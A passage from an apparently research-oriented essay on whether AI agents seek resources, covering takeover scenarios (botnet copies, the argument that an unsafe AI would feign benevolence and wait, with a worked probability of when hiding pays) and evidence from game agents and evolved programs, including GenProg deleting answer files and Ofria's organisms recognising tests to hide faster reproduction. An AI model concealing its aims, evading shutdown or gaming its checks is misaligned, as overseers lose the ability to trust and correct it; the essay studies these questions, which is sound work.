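Sotala called this relatively conservative, but it depends heavily on the inputs. Another study he cites found that botnets rarely had more than a few thousand usable machines. With 3,000 machines, the AI could run only about 100 copies. The mind might also need more computing power. Sotala quotes an estimate that simulating a human brain in real time would probably take at least $10^{18}$ operations per second. If so, all 350,000 machines couldn't run even one such mind in real time.

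Nor would thousands of stolen computers necessarily make a single mind much faster. If a fraction $f$ of its work can be divided among $n$ processors, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}.$$

If 90% of the work can be divided among processors, 12,000 of them make the mind less than ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% must still be done in sequence. The extra machines would be more useful for running separate copies of the mind, or for working on larger problems in more detail.

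It is also uncertain how much power a cleverer machine would gain. In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom points out that the changes in brain size and wiring that separate humans from other apes are small but had enormous consequences. He expects the much larger changes possible in machines to matter even more. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that brains had grown far more before humans appeared, but this gave our ancestors no comparable power. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a person is to a mouse.

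### Why the AI would wait

Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the main argument for secrecy in 2010. They said an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, because people might destroy it if they understood what it was going to do, and being destroyed would stop it from pursuing its goal.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of getting what it wants if it acts openly today. A year of quietly gathering computers and money would raise that to 60%, but there is a 30% chance that somebody will catch it during the year and shut it down. If it waits, its chance of success is

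$$0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42,$$

so it does much better to wait. It should act at once only if the chance of being caught is above about 83%. But this compares two ways of carrying out a plan that people would want to stop, and there may be a better plan. If honest work would certainly get the AI half of what it wants, and it values a certain half above a 42% chance of everything, it has no need to hide.

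Waiting also conflicts with Omohundro's argument that an agent should take resources before others do, since a rival may finish first while an AI spends a year preparing. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues instead that a machine which doesn't age could hold back for longer than people normally plan ahead. But with a 5% chance of discovery each year, the machine would have only a 36% chance of staying hidden for twenty years. It would also have to predict events far in advance. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a critic, Lawrence, who says that uncertainty about the future builds up so quickly that beyond a certain point extra computing power doesn't help.

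Good behaviour would be weak evidence of what such an AI would do with more power, as with Bostrom's machine that computes digits of pi. But only a fairly capable AI could keep up the pretence, because it would have to know that people can shut it down, predict what would alarm them and avoid slips. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected researchers to see plenty of harmless blunders in the laboratory first. An AI would give them that kind of warning only if it began seeking resources before it learned to hide.

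### Would its suppliers get rich too?

Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead of everyone else. He argued about it with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the exchange. ("Foom" is their word for an AI's very rapid improvement of itself.)

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the best ones to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, had come closest to trying it. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding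 in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson explained this by saying that most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He also listed conditions that keep one competitor from getting far ahead of the others. Firms that need inputs from one another share their gains, so a successful firm enriches its suppliers. Information leaks, and rivals copy whatever works. An AI that earned money and spent it on processors would therefore make chip companies richer as it grew, and its customers would find out what it could do.

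Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but wanted to add to it. He thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better mouse makes an engineer slightly quicker, while an AI that rewrites its own program improves the program that will do the next rewrite. Yudkowsky thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also suggested that one AI might take over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defend it against other AIs. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs should build on their successes more than human teams with tools do.

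Much of this disagreement is about speed. To catch up with an economy six million times its size, a project has to double about 22.5 times relative to everyone else. That takes more than 22 years if it doubles once a year, which gives suppliers and rivals plenty of time to notice, but about five months if it doubles once a week.

The speed of the Busy Child's progress in Barrat's story depends on every rewrite making it 3% more intelligent. At that rate, it needs about 234 rewrites to become a thousand times more intelligent, or one every 12 minutes for two days. If each gain were just 1% smaller than the one before (3%, then 2.97%, and so on), the AI would never become more than about 20 times as intelligent as it was at the start. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that an AI might run into diminishing returns of this kind, but still thought its progress would probably be fast.

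Hanson's point about suppliers applies best to an AI that pays for what it uses. An AI that seizes computers, as in Yudkowsky's example, doesn't share its gains with the chip company, so that part of the objection doesn't apply to it. But it still depends on the computers' owners, who pay for the electricity and can switch the machines off.

### Which of these were forecasts?

Barrat came closest to making a forecast. He wrote that AI driving humanity to extinction was "not just possible, but likely" unless people began to prepare very carefully. This is hard to defend because he wrote in his first chapter that any behaviour we can imagine for a superintelligence is potentially as true as any other, and if so, nobody could call one outcome likely. His forecast has to rest on the general arguments about goals and resources, with the Busy Child as an illustration.

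In a draft of the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) warns against storytellers who simply announce what AIs will do. He also describes the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it might not want to, so it doesn't follow that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. By the same reasoning, his story about laboratory orders shows at most what an AI could do. The timing is also tentative, since he says only that the process would "imaginably" take about a week.

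*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* calls Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's accounts "hypothetical example scenarios". Sotala's estimate of 12,000 copies depends on his assumptions about botnets, computers and minds. He also suspected that sudden takeovers had received too much attention, because digital minds that developed over years or decades could be dangerous too.

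If these stories are illustrations, showing that one of them is unlikely is not enough to refute the general claim that an AI could obtain computers and money. A plan with five steps, each 80% likely to succeed, has only about a 33% chance of working, but an AI with four such plans would have about an 80% chance that at least one worked, if their successes were independent. The routes in these scenarios are not independent, because purchase and theft both depend on a network connection, and earning usually does too. An AI without a connection would have to rely mainly on persuasion.

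## What did game-playing agents do with resources inside their games?

The machines in these scenarios were imaginary, but between 2013 and 2018 researchers trained real agents to play games, several of which had resources to gather, hoard or fight over. An agent that collects apples or gold may be a small, harmless example of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, depending on what its designers rewarded.

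In the apple game, training rewarded the agent for picking fruit, so we would expect it to pick fruit. The early argument was about resources that serve as a means to a reward, such as the ladder, which earned no reward itself, so only resources of that kind can test the argument.

### Minerals and gold, paid and unpaid

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players mine minerals and gas, spend them on buildings and soldiers, and try to destroy everything the opponent has built. In the paper *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released a version of the game for training agents, along with seven mini-games that each isolate part of the full game.

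Three of the mini-games involve minerals. Two reward the agent for collecting them, and in the third they are only a means to the reward. In CollectMineralShards, the agent steers two soldiers around a map and earns reward for the shards they pick up. CollectMineralsAndGas gives the agent a small base and rewards the total it collects in a fixed time. BuildMarines also starts with a small base but rewards only marines, the basic soldiers. To train one, the agent must first produce workers, mine minerals and put up two kinds of building.

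Vinyals and colleagues tried three designs of neural network. They trained each design 100 times on every mini-game, with different settings, for 600 million steps at a time. They also recorded the scores of a game tester at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and of a professional-level player, or grandmaster. The average scores were:

| Mini-game | Rewarded for | Random actions | Best trained agent | Game tester | Grandmaster |
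|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollectMineralShards | Shards picked up | 17 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | Minerals and gas collected | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| BuildMarines | Marines trained | Under 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The best agent reached 78% of the tester's score when picking up shards and 58% when mining, but only 4% on BuildMarines, where it had to use minerals to build marines. The best of many randomly generated, untrained networks did slightly better on that task, averaging 8 marines.

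These mini-games differ in what they reward, but BuildMarines also requires a longer chain of correct actions. An agent that acts at random trains less than one marine per game, so it rarely receives any reward to learn from, like an agent in the apple game that never wanders as far as the ladder. Even in CollectMineralsAndGas, which rewards gathering resources directly, only the best agent learned to raise its income by producing extra workers and sending them to mine.

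In full games of StarCraft II, none of the agents learned to beat the easiest built-in opponent even once. Vinyals and colleagues rewarded some agents only for the result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The most successful of these lifted its buildings and moved them out of range, and often survived until the game ended in a tie at the 30-minute limit. Other agents earned reward from a running score that rises as a player mines more. Most of them left the starting workers to mine and built nothing.

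An agent that can't work out that it needs an army is a poor test of whether agents gather resources in order to win. A later agent, in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), beat the grandmaster's scores in four of the seven mini-games, and DeepMind's AlphaStar went on to play the full game at a professional level. But AlphaStar's designers used statistics from human games to guide what it built and when, so it didn't have to discover on its own every step from gathering minerals to winning.

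Dota 2 offers a similar comparison with gold. Two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and heroes earn gold by killing enemies, then spend it on items that make them stronger. OpenAI, an AI company, trained five copies of one network to play as a team called OpenAI Five. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published the full list of rewards. A win earned each hero 5. A unit of gold earned the hero who collected it 0.006, and the designers shrank this payment by 40% for every ten minutes of play. At minute $t$, the reward per unit of gold was therefore

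$$0.006 \times 0.6^{\,t/10}.$$

At the start of a match, 833 gold for each hero earned as much reward as winning. After half an hour, it took about 3,860 gold per hero. These figures leave out a further adjustment, which subtracted whatever the opposing team was earning. Killing an enemy hero brought so much reward through gold and experience that the designers attached a penalty of 0.6 to each kill to keep the total from growing too large.

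OpenAI Five's pursuit of gold is therefore mostly evidence that it learned what its designers rewarded. How it used gold is more informative. A hero kept the reward for gaining gold even after spending it, and spending earned a tiny bonus of 0.0006 per unit, so nothing in the reward favoured hoarding. Early in training, the agents preferred big group fights to building up resources for later. As they improved, they concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, and when they were behind, they avoided fights and gathered resources. The final version used up resources more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. Berner and colleagues warn that the style of play is hard to analyse rigorously and that the rewards probably shaped it.

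The results from 2018 fit this description. In August, OpenAI Five played eight games against strong human teams, including two at The International, the game's main championship. It won three, all in under 25 minutes, and lost five, all after more than 35. An agent that neglects to build up for later would show this pattern, but so might any agent that wins by getting ahead early. The three wins were also shorter because the losing teams surrendered. In October, OpenAI Five beat a professional team three times, twice in games of more than 48 minutes.

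Berner and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that rewarded the agent only for the result of the match, so gold was useful only as a means to winning. The agent reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a simple hand-written program that could defeat beginners and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions in 2019. On this scale, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The agent seemed to play less effectively early in a match, but it learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

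This is better evidence for the early argument than anything OpenAI Five did while its designers were rewarding it for gold, but it is limited because the experiment measured the agent's skill, not how much it gathered. A hand-written script also chose the items for each hero, so the agent didn't have to learn what gold could buy, only that matches tended to go better after the actions that brought it in.

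Later work still commonly rewarded agents directly for gathering resources. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) gave its strategy-game agents a reward of 1 for each resource harvested and 10 for a win. The paper acknowledges that an agent could get more reward from useful-looking behaviour than from winning, and it says the same of OpenAI Five.

### Fighting over apples

In another group of experiments, the designers rewarded agents directly for collecting a resource and gave them an unrewarded way to keep others from it. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put two agents on a grid with a patch of apples. An agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected, and the apples grew back after a delay. Agents could also fire a beam that removed the other agent from the game for a set time after two hits. Firing earned no reward, so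 its only possible benefit was time alone with the apples.

The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. They measured aggression by counting how often agents fired while both agents were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful or the removal was brief. These differences appeared early, and when further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

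Three features of the agents also affected how much they fought:

- Agents that discounted future rewards less were more aggressive, probably because removing a rival pays off only later. But where apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even these agents didn't learn to attack.
- Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, which hardly depends on what the other agent does.
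- Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were less aggressive. The extra experience helped them more with dodging than with aiming.

In a second game by Leibo and colleagues, two wolves hunted prey and could earn more by catching it together. Larger networks made these agents more cooperative, because hunting together was the harder skill. In both games, larger networks made it easier to learn whichever profitable behaviour was more complicated, so the effect of network size in the first game does not show that more capable agents generally fight more.

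They also matched peaceful and aggressive agents against one another to see what each pairing earned. When individual and joint interests conflicted, the conflict was usually a prisoner's dilemma: each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one spends much of its time out of the game. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples.

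Each agent treated its rival as part of its surroundings and repeated what had worked, so it did not need to reason about the rival's plans. Leibo and colleagues say their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises by habit rather than deliberation. Their agents were therefore closer to the five-row table in the apple game than to Omohundro's chess robot. They still learned to take a step that earned no reward itself but brought in more apples.

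In that game, the apples grew back no matter how many the agents took. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples were left nearby. Twelve agents shared a large map. If a spot where an apple could grow had more than four apples within two squares of it, a new one appeared there with probability 0.1 at each step. With one or two nearby, the probability was 0.01. If agents stripped an area completely, nothing grew there again until the next episode.

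An apple on the ground was therefore a means to more apples as well as a reward for whoever picked it. A single agent with a small map to itself learned this, and its harvesting was efficient and sustainable. Twelve agents learning together behaved differently as training went on:

1. **Up to about episode 900.** The agents began by moving at random and then learned to head for dense patches of apples. Firing the beam brought no benefit, and they soon stopped doing it. Apples remained plentiful.
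2. **From about episode 900 to 1,500.** The agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they had been moving at random.
3. **After about episode 1,500.** The agents learned to fire at one another when apples were very scarce. Harvests recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original level.

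The second phase resembles Omohundro's argument that an agent should hurry to take resources before others do. An agent that left an apple to help the patch regrow would probably lose it to another agent. But the agents were rewarded for the apples themselves, so the rush shows how competition affects rewarded gathering and isn't evidence that agents would gather without a reward.

Fighting improved the harvest because a hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps, so fewer agents were picking at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode. Late in training, an agent always earned more by using the beam, however many of the others used it. If all twelve agents followed that incentive, they would all fight, but the group earned most when only five did.

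In one version of the game, only one of the twelve agents could fire, to test whether it would claim territory. That agent learned to guard a small area and keep the others out. It left enough apples for the area to recover and collected more than the other agents, which stripped most of the rest of the map. It was not rewarded for holding territory, and this is probably the clearest case in these games of an agent gaining control of a resource because control was useful.

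Scarcity started the fighting in this experiment but doesn't fully explain it. As training continued, agents learned to fire even at higher and higher levels of apple abundance. This may be because an abundant patch won't last if eleven other agents can reach it, so an agent can gain by driving them off early.

Whether fighting helps the group depends on how the resource grows back. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses the two-agent type of game, but with language models writing the agents' policies. Apples in that game grow back on a fixed timer, so attacks waste time and lower the total harvest. Other papers have used the game to test remedies. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), for example, tested agents designed to cooperate.

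### Giving up pieces to win

Chess is a cleaner test because a program can learn it without being rewarded for captures. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and trained by playing against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) scored each game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero's network estimated this result from the board position, and a search used the estimates to choose a move. Its main opponent, Stockfish, evaluated positions with human-designed features, including points for each piece.

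Like the ladder, chess pieces nevertheless came to matter to AlphaZero because of what they led to. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compared the network's evaluations with Stockfish's count of material (the pieces each side has, weighted by their usual worth). The network learned the importance of material mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000 of a million-step training run, and refined its estimate afterwards.

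AlphaZero's piece values were also fairly conventional. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimated them from the results of AlphaZero's games. If a pawn is worth 1, a knight was worth 3.05, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5. Beginners usually learn 3, 3, 5 and 9.

But AlphaZero often sacrificed pieces early for advantages that took a long time to appear, and it seemed to value material less than is usual in modern chess (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). Its own pieces became more active and its opponent's less so. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

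These findings are compatible because the estimated piece values are averages, while the decision to sacrifice a piece depends on its value in a particular position. Under AlphaZero's reward, the expected result is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If keeping a knight gives it a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing, the expected result is 0.10. If giving up the knight for an attack changes those chances to 45% and 30%, the expected result rises to 0.15, so AlphaZero should give it up.

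If the designers had also rewarded the program with 0.02 for each pawn's worth of material it kept, keeping the knight would have been worth an extra 0.06, for a total of 0.16. The program would then have kept a piece that was making it less likely to win. Rewarding material directly can therefore cause hoarding that a program with only the final goal would avoid.

AlphaZero supports the modest part of the early argument. It received no reward for material but learned to take pieces because they helped it win, and it came closer to planning ahead than the apple-picking agents did. It also shows that an agent that treats a resource purely as a means will give it up when something else serves the goal better. Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected this too, since neither claimed that an agent would hoard resources that didn't help it.

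### Starting again with nothing

The agents in these games took more of a resource when it was scarce or more useful to them. The two agents with the beam fought hardest where apples grew back slowly, OpenAI Five gathered when it was behind, and AlphaZero's captures depended on the position. This is roughly what the early writers would have predicted about resources inside a game. People have long observed the same thing in fisheries, where territories sometimes emerge, and Perolat and colleagues designed their experiment partly to study such cases.

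The games could not test whether an agent would keep accumulating resources without limit. An episode of either apple game lasted 1,000 steps, then the apples returned to their starting places and every agent started again with nothing. A Dota 2 hero couldn't carry unspent gold into the next match, and a chess program starts each game with a full set of pieces. Rewards stopped when the episode ended, so agents gained nothing by building up reserves for afterwards. Bostrom's paperclip maker, by contrast, has no last step, so more resources never stop being useful to it.

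However, the policy did carry over from one episode to the next. Perolat and colleagues built maps with four walled regions, which were easier to guard when each had only one entrance. On these maps, the first agent that learned to keep the others out took most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up when all four regions were equally productive, but never did when one region grew apples faster than the rest. Every agent started each episode with no apples and no territory, but the leading agent had already learned how to get them.

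## Did any agent of that period take resources from outside its game?

Omohundro expected a chess robot to go after real computers and money, which, unlike the apples and gold in a game, remain when an episode ends. A clear example from 2013 to 2018 would be an RL agent that ended up with more computing power or money than its developers had given it.

Neither the papers on AlphaZero nor the accounts of the agents best known for misbehaving in games describe an agent taking resources from outside its game. However, several programs produced by artificial evolution did interfere with the real computers they ran on.

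### Screens and boards

DeepMind's Atari agents of 2013–2015 learned to play old console games with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much reward each possible action will bring. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes the standard set-up, which the three researchers also used for their own agent. The network receives the four most recent screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and returns a joystick movement. The agent can't see the processor that runs the game, and it has no action for obtaining another. Researchers later gave some agents web browsers, which can reach online shops.

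AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, could act only on a board. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had 362 options in Go, one for each point on the board and one for passing. In chess, AlphaZero had 4,672 options, one for each combination of 64 starting squares and 73 ways to move a piece. Many of these moves are illegal in any given position, and the program set their probability to zero before choosing, so it could not make an illegal move.

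### AlphaZero's chips and clock

More computing power would have helped AlphaZero, just as Omohundro assumed for his robot. When Silver and colleagues varied its thinking time, its playing strength rose with the time available. They published a preliminary account in December 2017. A year later, the full paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gave some different figures:

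| | 2017 account | 2018 account |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that generated practice games | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 5,000 first-generation TPUs |
| Chips that trained the network | 64 second-generation TPUs | 16 second-generation TPUs |
| AlphaZero's hardware in the chess match | One machine with 4 TPUs | One machine with 4 TPUs and 44 ordinary processor cores |
| Time limit in the chess match | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |

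AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours, using more than 5,000 TPUs (tensor processing units), Google's chips for neural networks. After training, it ran on four.

The developers also decided how it spent its time. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, AlphaZero used one twentieth of its remaining time on each move in the 2018 match. If it has $T_n$ minutes left after $n$ moves, then

$$T_{n+1} = 0.95\,T_n + 0.25, \qquad T_n = 5 + 175 \times 0.95^n.$$

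AlphaZero spent nine minutes on its first move and about 82 seconds on its forty-first, and in a very long game it would have approached 15 seconds per move. A good human player spends longer on difficult positions, but AlphaZero had no opportunity to learn this because it ran 800 simulations before every move in training.

Silver and colleagues say they chose the 2017 settings to match computer chess tournaments. They also switched off pondering, or thinking during the opponent's turn. Some computer chess enthusiasts thought the match was unfair to Stockfish, AlphaZero's opponent. The chess news site chess24 reported their complaints that Stockfish had too little memory and an unusual number of cores, and that a fixed minute per move prevented it from managing its own time. In the 2018 match, Stockfish had the same 44 cores as in its world championship and 32 times as much memory for storing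 positions as in 2017. AlphaZero still won easily, and in a further test it beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. In all these games, both programs used only the hardware and time that people gave them.

### Who bought the processors?

The computing power used to train such systems was growing fast. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It measures computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or about $10^{20}$ operations.

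By this measure, DQN took only 0.000027 petaflop/s-days to train. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took about 0.0058, and AlphaGo Zero took more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. The increase from DQN to AlphaGo Zero was therefore

$$\frac{300{,}000 \times 0.0058}{0.000027} \approx 64 \text{ million times.}$$

OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right to within a factor of two or three, so the ratio is rough, but the growth was clearly very large.

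OpenAI explains these figures by saying that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Omohundro had predicted that the programs themselves would acquire resources. Most large projects used between one and eight graphics chips in 2012–2014, and between 10 and 100 in 2014–2016. By 2018, OpenAI believed the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars to buy. DeepMind and its parent company, Alphabet, paid for AlphaZero.

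The programs' good results probably encouraged companies to buy more chips, but this is a poor example of an agent seeking resources. AlphaZero's training rewarded it for winning games, and a later decision by Alphabet to buy more chips could not affect games AlphaZero had already played.

### Evolved programs that affected real computers

The closest cases come from digital evolution, in which researchers breed programs instead of training them by RL. They copy a program many times with random changes, keep the copies that do best, and repeat. A fitness function, a score chosen by the researcher, usually determines which copies do best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about programs that surprised the people who bred them.

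The table compares four of their cases with two well-known game players from the same period as AlphaZero:

| Program | Method | What it exploited | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-in-a-row player (1997) | Evolution | Opponents that ran out of memory | Wins by forfeit |
| Programs bred by GenProg | Evolution | Weaknesses in the tests | High test scores |
| Tierra programs (1990) | Evolution | Other programs' code and virtual processors | Processing time inside a simulation |
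| Thompson's circuit | Evolution | Physical quirks of one chip | Better recognition of signals |
| Q*bert player (2018) | Evolution | A fault in the game | Almost a million points |
| CoastRunners boat (2016) | RL | Targets that reappeared | More points than human players |

The five-in-a-row player came from a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students entered programs in a tournament of noughts and crosses on an infinite board, where five in a row wins. One entry used an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. Whenever it opened a game with such a move, the opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include the square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

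If an opponent stored the whole board as a grid, at one byte per square, a move a million squares away along both axes would require a trillion bytes, far more than an ordinary computer of 1997 could hold.

This player used real computer memory to win, but the memory belonged to its opponents and it kept none of it. The effect was closer to the beam in the apple games, which removed a rival. Still, the case shows a weakness in the argument that a game-playing agent can't affect anything outside its game. The player made only ordinary moves, but these crashed real programs because other people's code handled them badly. Restricting an agent's actions limits what it can do directly, but a fault elsewhere can give a permitted move effects that nobody planned.

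GenProg is a system that repairs faulty computer programs by evolution, and its fitness function counts how many tests a repaired program passes. In one experiment, a program scored better the more closely its output matched answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files. The researchers' test gave a perfect score when a file was missing, so that program and all the others in its generation appeared to be perfect even though they were still broken.

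In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. These programs had more access to a real computer than AlphaZero did, since they could delete files on it. Yet by sleeping they used less processor time than the limit allowed, whereas Omohundro's argument would lead us to expect a program that could use more to do so.

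Programs in Tierra did take processing time from one another. The biologist Tom Ray built Tierra as a virtual machine, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves with occasional errors. It had no fitness function, and programs became more common by copying themselves more successfully than others. Some evolved into parasites, which had shorter code because they ran a neighbour's copying instructions instead of their own. Other programs then evolved to capture the parasites' processors and use them to copy their own code.

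Extra processing time helped these programs reproduce, and nobody had rewarded them for taking it. Of the cases here, this best matches the prediction that a program will take computing power because it is useful. But Ray's software simulated the processors, so they count as resources inside the game.

The engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. He then disabled the parts of the chip that weren't connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but the circuit performed worse. It had been using some kind of electromagnetic link with parts that he thought were idle. In a sense, the circuit had used hardware that nobody had assigned to it, though those parts were on the chip from the beginning and the circuit had no means of getting a second chip.

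Some evolved programs also used more and more real computing power without benefiting from the extra power. Researchers found that programs tended to grow longer with each generation, until the whole experiment ran very slowly. Most of the added code did nothing, but it survived because it made random changes less likely to hit the code that mattered, so a long program's offspring were more likely to work. The growing use of memory and processor time was a side effect of this protection. An observer who measured only resource use might easily mistake it for resource-seeking.

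### Points from a broken game

Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved a neural network to play the Atari game Q\*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered versions of the network, had each one play, and combined the best 50 into the starting point for the next round. A training run used 400 processors for ten hours. The researchers provided the processors, with support from a computing programme of the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

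One of the evolved players completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, apparently at random. The platforms started to blink, and the game didn't move on to the next level as it should have. The player then gained points very quickly, reaching almost a million by the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was about 24,000, and the game's original developers didn't know about the fault. In 22 of 30 test games, however, the same network failed to trigger the fault and got a low score.

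Another of these players repeatedly jumped off the pyramid so that an enemy would follow it and die. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say the player lost a life each time but earned enough points to win another, while Lehman and colleagues say the game failed to count the lost life. On either account, the player gained only points and lives. It exploited a fault in real software, but this gave it no control over the computer that ran the game.

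The boat in the racing game CoastRunners is the clearest RL example. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent whose reward was the game's score. People usually try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more than human players on average.

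DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. It notes that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". To make a reward potential-based, designers give every situation a value and reward only the change in value from one step to the next. If we ignore discounting, a lap that starts and ends in the same situation then earns nothing, so the boat would have had no reason to circle.

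People sometimes cite the boat as a warning about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, and it is a good one. But it adds little evidence about resource-seeking beyond what came from agents that learned to gather gold because their designers rewarded them for it. The boat exploited a badly chosen reward and accumulated only points.

### Would anyone have noticed?

None of these works reports an RL agent of the period that acquired computing power or money from outside its game. But they cover only a few famous systems and a collection of anecdotes, so they can't establish that it never happened. An incident could have gone unnoticed or unpublished.

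If an agent had used extra processors to play much better, its developers would probably have noticed. Developers watch an agent's scores closely, and a sudden improvement often made the researchers in Lehman and colleagues' collection suspicious. In one case, an engineer was evolving a system to brake aircraft as they landed on a ship, and it produced nearly perfect results almost immediately. He investigated and found that the simulator sometimes recorded enormous forces as zero because they overflowed its arithmetic. Developers could more easily have missed a gain that made no difference to the agent's play, such as one chip added to AlphaZero's 5,000, an increase of 0.02%.

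An experiment by the researcher Charles Ofria produced a simple kind of concealment in digital organisms that had no understanding of what would alarm people. Writers who imagined AIs acting in secret usually gave them enough intelligence to predict this. Ofria wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent.

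The rate of reproduction stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop reproducing until the test was over. He then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' reproduction, and they evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could reproduce faster afterwards.

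So a program can evolve to cheat on a test without understanding its examiners, if the test determines which programs survive. Ofria noticed the cheating because the rate of reproduction was rising outside the test. He eventually solved the problem by comparing each program with its ancestors and removing any that would have reproduced faster than those ancestors.

Unpublished incidents are a more serious gap. Lehman and colleagues say most such surprises never reach a journal because researchers consider surprise too subjective for a scientific paper, the strange behaviour often has nothing to do with the question they are studying, and papers normally report only the final, successful experiments. A researcher who finds a fault usually fixes it and starts again. When Lehman and colleagues asked for stories, they received 90 submissions, most of which had probably circulated only by word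 of mouth. They sent their request to digital evolution mailing lists, so their collection might not include an incident at an RL laboratory.

How many incidents could be missing from the record depends on how often people publish them. If ten occurred, and each independently had a 10% chance of being published, the chance that none was published would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about 0.1%.

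A case of an agent obtaining real money or renting a computer would surely have been more likely to be published than an ordinary software fault. OpenAI wrote publicly about a boat going in circles in a video game, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has an entry for it. A company might have preferred to keep a theft quiet, but its researchers would have recognised how unusual it was. Small accidents are much more likely to have gone unreported. If an Atari agent found moves that made the game program use more memory, the result would probably have looked like a crash, and somebody would have restarted the computer.

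## Why would training produce resource-seeking in one setting and not in another?

The agents of 2013–2018 may have left real computers alone because getting another computer wasn't worth the effort, because they had no action that could get them one, or because training never led them to the right actions. A small model of a chess program helps to separate these three explanations, which have different implications for later agents.

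### A second computer

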